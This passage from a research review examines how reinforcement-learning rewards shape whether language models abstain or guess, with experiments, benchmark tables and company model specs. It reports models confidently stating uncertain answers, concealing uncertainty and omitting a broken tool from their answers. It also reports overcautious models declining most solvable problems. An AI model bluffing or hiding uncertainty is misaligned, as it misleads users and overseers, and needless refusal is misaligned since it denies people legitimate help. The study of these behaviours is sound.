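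GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. In the group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, changing the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 leaves the scores at +2.6 for the abstention and −0.4 for each wrong answer, because the gap between the rewards and the standard deviation both shrink to a tenth. The size of the reward for abstaining matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. Wei and colleagues' model probably produced more such groups than Zhang and colleagues' model, because it had search results to read while Zhang's answered from memory.

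The same arithmetic would apply to a bonus for specificity. A group might contain only "I don't know" and specific wrong answers, with the wrong answers earning slightly more because a rater or reward model rewards detail. GRPO would then push the model towards guessing as strongly as if the difference in reward were large. A small bonus for specificity could therefore have a strong effect under this kind of training, though nobody seems to have tested this.

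### Penalising needless abstention

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang and colleagues used different rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining could incur a penalty. They tested three penalty sizes on a model with 3 billion parameters.

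| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Before training, the model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. With the full penalty, it abstained three times as often on the unanswerable ones, while its rate on answerable questions barely changed. It became more willing to abstain and better at choosing when to. Without the penalty, the model abstained on over a third of the answerable questions.

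The last row is consistent with Shi and colleagues' findings. The model almost stopped saying "I don't know" when its training included no questions for which that was the right reply. That version also had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 10 points above the finished model, so a developer who tests only on answerable questions would choose it.

### Answering better and abstaining better

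Zhang and colleagues used their split of selective risk to see whether abstention training lowers the error rate through better answers or better abstentions. They compared TruthRL, at matched coverage, with a simple alternative that lets the unchanged starting model answer every question, then withholds the answers that score lowest on an outside measure of confidence.

They tried three outside measures. The simplest is the average log-probability the model gives to the words of its answer. The second is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its proposed answer is true. For the third, semantic entropy, they sampled ten more answers, grouped those that mean the same thing, and treated a wide spread of meanings as a sign of doubt. The table shows averages over three models and three sets of factual questions.

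| Method | Abstentions that fell on would-be errors | Net gain in right answers, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |
| Starting model, semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |
| Starting model, probability of "True" | 74.84% | about 0 |
| Starting model, probability of the words | 59.47% | about 0 |

TruthRL's abstentions were no better targeted than those of a semantic entropy filter. Its advantage came from improving the model's answers, which a filter leaves unchanged. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally got about 40% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. TruthRL and the filter each declined 27% of all the questions, and 86% of TruthRL's abstentions and 87% of the filter's were on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. Among the remaining answers, 16% were wrong with TruthRL and 22% with the filter.

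Zhang and colleagues concluded that a developer could train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a filter. They trained the same models with a reward only for correct answers, then filtered the answers using either semantic entropy or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. When answering the same share of questions as the standard TruthRL models, the accuracy-trained models had an average error rate of 26.0% with the probe and 27.4% with semantic entropy, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL. The untrained models with semantic entropy had an average error rate of 31.3%.

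The differences between the top three are small, and the probe needs a set of graded answers. But a developer can make the filter stricter or more lenient at any time, whereas each TruthRL model has a more or less fixed abstention rate.

### Which kind of erosion right-only training causes

Training on right answers alone clearly causes the first kind of erosion, a lower reject threshold, so models answer questions on which they used to abstain. Zhang and colleagues' results help show whether it also causes the second kind, a loss of the ability to tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

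Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set. The three confidence measures that need no graded answers mostly changed little for the two Qwen models, but for Llama they often became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

The probe held up much better. Zhang and colleagues fitted it again after training, and it then separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The information was therefore still somewhere in the model, or at least in the way the model represents a question. (A probe may partly learn that certain topics are hard, which is useful for filtering but isn't quite the same as the model being unsure.)

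This makes the second kind of erosion a matter of degree. Training that rewards only correct answers can weaken the doubt a model expresses without destroying the internal information that a new filter could use. A developer with graded answers can mostly repair the damage, but an ordinary user sees only the model's text and has no probe to read that information.

The first kind of erosion, in which a model has only lowered its threshold for answering, is also harder to reverse than it sounds. A stricter instruction should work in principle, but Shi and colleagues' models hardly ever said "I don't know" even though every prompt included an instruction to say it, and Gao and colleagues' model couldn't recover even when a later reward favoured abstaining. A model can keep the information it needs to abstain well but no longer tend to act on it.

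Reasoning models sometimes write that a question lacks necessary information and then answer it anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether a model had recognised, in its reasoning before each final answer, that information was missing. After ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing information, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the problem in 77.8% of such questions but abstained on only 63.6%, so it answered at least 14% of them despite recognising the problem. When Gu and colleagues trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't, the models abstained nearly every time they recognised a problem.

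### Quality scores and stated confidence as guides to abstention

A reward model trained on people's preferences can also serve as the filter that decides when a model should abstain. DeepMind's GopherCite, a system from 2022, answered questions with a supporting quotation from a web page. DeepMind trained a reward model on people's comparisons of such answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to score well. The system also used this score to abstain, declining to give any answer that scored below a cut-off.

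People judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions to be high quality. When the system declined to answer the one-third of questions on which its answers scored lowest, 90% of the remaining answers were high quality. On a set of open-ended questions that ask for explanations, the share rose from 67% to 80%. A quality score therefore doesn't have to work against abstention. The figures for the factual questions imply that about 40% of the withheld answers were poor, compared with 20% of all answers, but the other 60% were good.

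Two features of the design made this possible. The raters could see the quoted evidence, so they had a better chance of catching an invented detail than raters relying on common sense. The score also compared answers with each other, and "I don't know" wasn't scored, so it couldn't rank below a confident guess. A reward model that mostly measured specificity would be a poor filter, because an invented birth date for Racim is as specific as the real one.

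A separate filter can also fail on unfamiliar questions. Terven and colleagues trained one to predict whether answers from Qwen3-14B were right, and compared it with one based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. On TriviaQA, the trained filter let through more answers (31% against 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23%). On Natural Questions, where they applied the trained filter without refitting it, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong. Under their scoring, which penalises errors heavily, always abstaining would have scored better.

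They also trained the model itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning with three runs each. The differences between versions changed direction from run to run, so the results were inconclusive.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and earns

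$$y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so earns 0.09 points on average. If it claims 90% confidence instead, it loses 0.27. The best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and an honest estimate of how likely that is.

RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with honestly stated confidence $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which is never negative, so the reward gives no incentive to withhold an answer. Readers can instead use the stated confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, or a filter can withhold answers below a chosen confidence. Each user can therefore set their own threshold, whereas TruthRL trains a single one into the model. RLCR also protects against the second kind of erosion more directly than a reward for correctness alone, because overstating confidence lowers the reward.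 Later preference tuning could undo some of this benefit if the reward model, like the two that Leng and colleagues tested, gives higher scores to replies that claim high confidence.

### The cost of overcorrection

Rewarding abstention too strongly makes a model less useful. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with TruthRL's fixed reward, its error rate on a set of biomedical questions fell from 44% to 4%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 56% to 39%. That may be a good trade for a doctor who can look up the questions the model doesn't answer, but it is a worse one for somebody asking about films.

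In Jha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of the medical questions at the highest reward. Compared with the original model, which had no option to abstain, it gave about 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 20 fewer right ones, so nearly half of its abstentions replaced right answers. Shi and colleagues found a similar loss. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

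The habit of abstaining can also spread beyond the questions used in training. Wei and colleagues tested a version of R-Tuning, a supervised method, that labels a question "I don't know" if the model never answers it correctly in 256 attempts. After they trained a model this way on factual questions, it declined 91% of grade-school mathematics problems and solved 2%, down from 83% before the training. Gao and colleagues saw the same failure on multiple-choice science questions, where R-Tuning cut Llama's right answers from 82% to 10% and raised its abstentions from almost none to 88%. More than three-quarters of those abstentions were on questions the original model had answered correctly. A developer with such a model would have good reason to start penalising "I don't know" again.

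## Observations of released models and their makers' rules

Companies that sell chatbots rarely publish the rewards they train with, so outsiders mostly have to study the finished models. These studies cover the systems people use, whereas most of the training experiments used small open models. The drawback is that two released models nearly always differ in many ways at once.

### Early comparisons

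OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains one of the few published measurements of a commercial model before and after post-training, which is all training after the initial training on text, including preference tuning. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and compared the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was right. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

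Preference tuning can be expected to reduce calibration somewhat even if raters' preferences are harmless, because it shifts the model's probabilities towards replies that earn more reward. But GPT-4 had to pick an option on every question in the multiple-choice test, so the test doesn't show whether it became less willing to abstain. The test also doesn't show that GPT-4 lost its ability to tell hard questions from easy ones.

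In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024; a different Zhou from the one who studied hedging) compared older and newer models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. They scored each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant on tasks that included addition, anagrams and geography. The later models, which were larger and had more training in following instructions, gave more right answers and avoided fewer questions, but they gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. They didn't reliably avoid harder questions more often, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

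Critics of preference tuning would predict this pattern. However, some of the decline was a real improvement, because "avoidant" also covered off-topic replies, which models without instruction training often produce. Model size and training also changed together.

### Questions that nobody could answer

AbstentionBench avoids one of these problems, because its unanswerable questions always call for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test 20 leading models from early 2025 on 20 datasets. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning models train on most.

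This agrees with the "hallucination tax" experiments, in which models rewarded only for correct answers almost stopped saying "I don't know". The decline in abstention therefore need not come from raters who prefer specific replies.

The models may well detect that a question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Gu and colleagues found the same gap between detection and abstention in what such models write while reasoning.

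### Models that know the penalty

If a model fails to abstain only because it has no reason to, it should abstain more when the prompt states a penalty for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 frontier models of the time, using questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt allowed the model to abstain, stated the penalty for a wrong answer and asked it to maximize its expected score.

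The table shows what each penalty implies. The last column gives the average score per question for an imaginary model that answers everything and gets 90% right. A model that always abstains scores 0.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Score of a model that is 90% right and never abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.4 |
| 25 | 96% | −1.6 |
| 100 | 99% | −9.1 |

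The released models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. On GSM8K, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 hardly changed how often they abstained or were wrong. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner did no better than the rest, and some became less accurate under higher penalties.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override a habit that thousands of training steps have reinforced. But overconfidence could produce much the same result. A model that assigns 99.9% confidence to every answer should answer even when an error loses 100 points, and language models tend to overstate their confidence. The tests also used answerable questions that a model can often work out, so they don't show how the same models would have responded to a stated penalty when asked for obscure birth dates.

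### Training with different penalties

As a remedy, Mohamadi and colleagues train models with the penalty. Their reward, Reinforced Hesitation, is TruthRL's three-way reward with an adjustable penalty for errors.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was trained on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, its errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

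Training with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. After about 80 steps, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. An experimenter who stopped at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty had ruined the model.

The penalty's size mattered more in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment than in Zhang and colleagues', where abstention jumped at the smallest change in reward. One likely reason is that Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so a larger penalty produces a larger training signal.

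A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3.5-4B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The abstention rate for a penalty of 1 and the share of problems answered correctly for a penalty of 10 are each 100% minus the other two figures for that penalty.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

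In the first step, the model gave up one right answer per 100 problems and avoided about five errors. When the penalty rose from 1 to 10, it gave up about seven right answers for every further error avoided. That is a good trade if an error loses ten points, but a terrible one if it loses only one point.

Each of these models has one fixed level of caution. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty with each question needs a single model that adjusts its caution to the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty across problems and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty did slightly better. Training on stated penalties therefore helps, but the model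 in this experiment did not follow them closely.

Some of the trained abstentions also depended on chance. When the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 said "I don't know", the researchers asked again until it answered, up to 64 times in all. Its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of the abstentions that disappeared became right answers. At those odds, answering scores higher on average than abstaining under a penalty of 1, so the model was more cautious than its reward required, at least on puzzles it could solve on a later attempt.

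### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

A company can greatly change its models' abstention rate in a single generation. In OpenAI's article accompanying *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

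The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and only 2 fewer right ones. If the two models knew about the same amount, roughly 96% of the newer model's additional abstentions were on questions it would have got wrong. Random abstention would have put that figure at about 76%, so the newer model was probably good at choosing which questions to skip, in addition to answering fewer of them.

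o4-mini would still rank above GPT-5-thinking-mini on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. If each error loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so both do worse than a model that always abstains.

Two details complicate the comparison. OpenAI defines abstention here as giving "no specific answer", so the 52% may include coarse answers. In Haas and colleagues' results, the full-size GPT-5 still answered nearly every question, so the change did not extend to the whole GPT-5 family.

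### Where models stood in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on factual questions and penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong, which implies a reject threshold of 50%.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43. The next month, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy. On this version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. (Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, as it announced in *Introducing Claude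 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

Part of this rise comes from models knowing more. When GPT-5.5 was current, the highest share of correct answers Artificial Analysis had recorded was 57%. Fable 5.1 later reached 67% on the original questions.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. The remainder are abstentions and partial answers. In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can score this low while answering almost nothing correctly, as long as it abstains on nearly all the other questions.

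Combining the published scores on v1.1 gives a fuller picture of two leading models, though the results may be off by a point or so because the scores are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Errors among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three, compared with one time in nine for Carbon. Fable 5.1 is preferable if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is preferable otherwise.

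Carbon answers fewer questions than Fable 5.1, so its lower error count doesn't necessarily mean it is the better judge of its own knowledge. If Fable 5.1 withheld its least certain answers until it answered as few questions as Carbon, it would match Carbon's error count if about 65% of the withheld answers were wrong. It is unknown whether Fable 5.1's confidence identifies its wrong answers that reliably.

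Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%. Its net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right and leave about half or more without a full answer, which is very cautious by 2025 standards.

The companies' rankings have also changed, so a company's tendency to make cautious or bold models evidently isn't fixed. In the first results, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correct answers. In October 2026, Gemini models had the two lowest hallucination rates and Claude models had the most correct answers. The change at Anthropic was visible earlier in the year. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

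### What the makers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstains less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower than Mythos 5's, by less than the margin of error, and still higher than that of any other Claude model. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more restrictions on sensitive subjects such as biology.

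If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out. This could happen if Mythos 5.1 began answering questions it had about an even chance of getting right, or if it learned some new facts and, separately, became more willing to bluff. These explanations have very different implications, but the totals aren't enough to tell which is correct.

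Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. An abstention rate alone would not reveal this, because a model can answer without disclosing its uncertainty.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. The Next Web (2026) reports a fall in Astra's hallucination rate from 12.2% to 4.2%. Neither of the card's two measures counts abstentions, so the improvement could come from knowing more, checking more or saying less. The test also tends to favour any newer model, because the conversations were chosen for older models' errors.

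Two other results in the card are closer to abstention. In one test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally require a web search, but the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's answers left out this problem ten times as often as Astra's did. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol for several kinds of misbehaviour, including concealed uncertainty. These results suggest that Astra more often discloses what it couldn't do, though they concern missing tools and unfinished work more than missing knowledge.

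### What the makers' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. According to Kalai and colleagues, it prefers a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than state something confidently that may be wrong. The first edition, from 2024, ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
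2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

Unlike most benchmarks, this order ranks abstaining above every kind of error, but it doesn't set the size of the gaps between outcomes, so it doesn't fix a reject threshold. Suppose a confident right answer earns 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If $p$ is the chance of being right, a confident answer earns $4p$ on average, a hedged one $1+2p$ and no answer 2. All three are equal when $p$ is 50%. A confident answer is best above 50% and abstaining is best below it, so a model gains nothing by hedging.

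If a right answer loses only half a point for being hedged, so that it earns 3.5, the best policy changes to abstaining when the chance of being right is below 40%, hedging between 40% and 67%, and answering confidently above that. Both sets of points follow OpenAI's ranking. A developer who turned the ranking into a reward would therefore have to decide how many points to deduct for a hedge, and a rater who finds hedged answers irritating could deduct enough that hedging is never the best choice.

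The Model Spec also discourages pointless hedging. It says the model should mention uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does. For example, someone engraving Racim's birth date on a plaque needs to know that the day may be wrong, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the century.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. Under it, Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is, which rules out both bluffing and feigning doubt. Claude should also avoid being deliberately vague, though the constitution adds that openly declining to answer doesn't have to be vague. The early dialogue scores combined vagueness with declining to answer, which the constitution treats as separate. By its standard, a model that lacks an answer is being clear and honest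 if it says "I don't know", but not if it uses generalities to hide the gap.

OpenAI's ranking has no separate place for a coarse answer such as "in the 1890s", since it is a confident right answer to a less exact question. Under Anthropic's rule, the same answer is fine if the model knows only the decade, but evasive if it knows the date and withholds it. The wording is identical in both cases, so a rater who sees only the reply can't apply the rule.

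Both companies use these documents in training. OpenAI's card describes teaching the model to understand the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples, and Anthropic says its post-training aims at the values in the constitution. But a written rule is weak evidence of what a model will do. For example, Opus 5's unacknowledged doubts are the kind of behaviour the constitution tells Claude to avoid.

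### Why these comparisons don't isolate specificity

To attribute a drop in abstention to a reward for specific answers, an observer would have to know that the reward existed and that little else had changed. The companies publish too little to establish either. Anthropic's card mentions that the company employs crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, but doesn't give their instructions. OpenAI's card describes the company's reinforcement learning only in general terms. Neither card reports how much weight specific, detailed or interesting replies carry.

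A new model may also have learned more facts, trained longer on problems with checkable answers, imitated different example replies or been rewarded for abstaining. The training experiments show that several of these changes can each shift the abstention rate by tens of percentage points. GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate could therefore reflect a new reward for abstaining that was strong enough to hide the effect of raters' preference for specific answers. Mythos 5.1 could have begun to abstain less even if raters' preferences had not changed.

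OpenAI is aware that its tests can reward detail for its own sake. It explains in its card that longer replies to the medical questions in HealthBench have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so it adjusts the scores for length. On the version for clinicians, a reply loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI applies this correction to the reported scores and doesn't state in the card whether training includes anything similar.

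Outsiders could check whether models with a more engaging or detailed style also abstain less. Besides its factual benchmark, Artificial Analysis runs one for communication style, which covers 30 judged personality traits and 21 measured characteristics. But models from one company tend to share a style, training data and a policy on abstention, so the 86 models in the October results would amount to far fewer independent cases. A strong correlation might only reflect one company's separate decisions to favor a lively style and to reward guessing.
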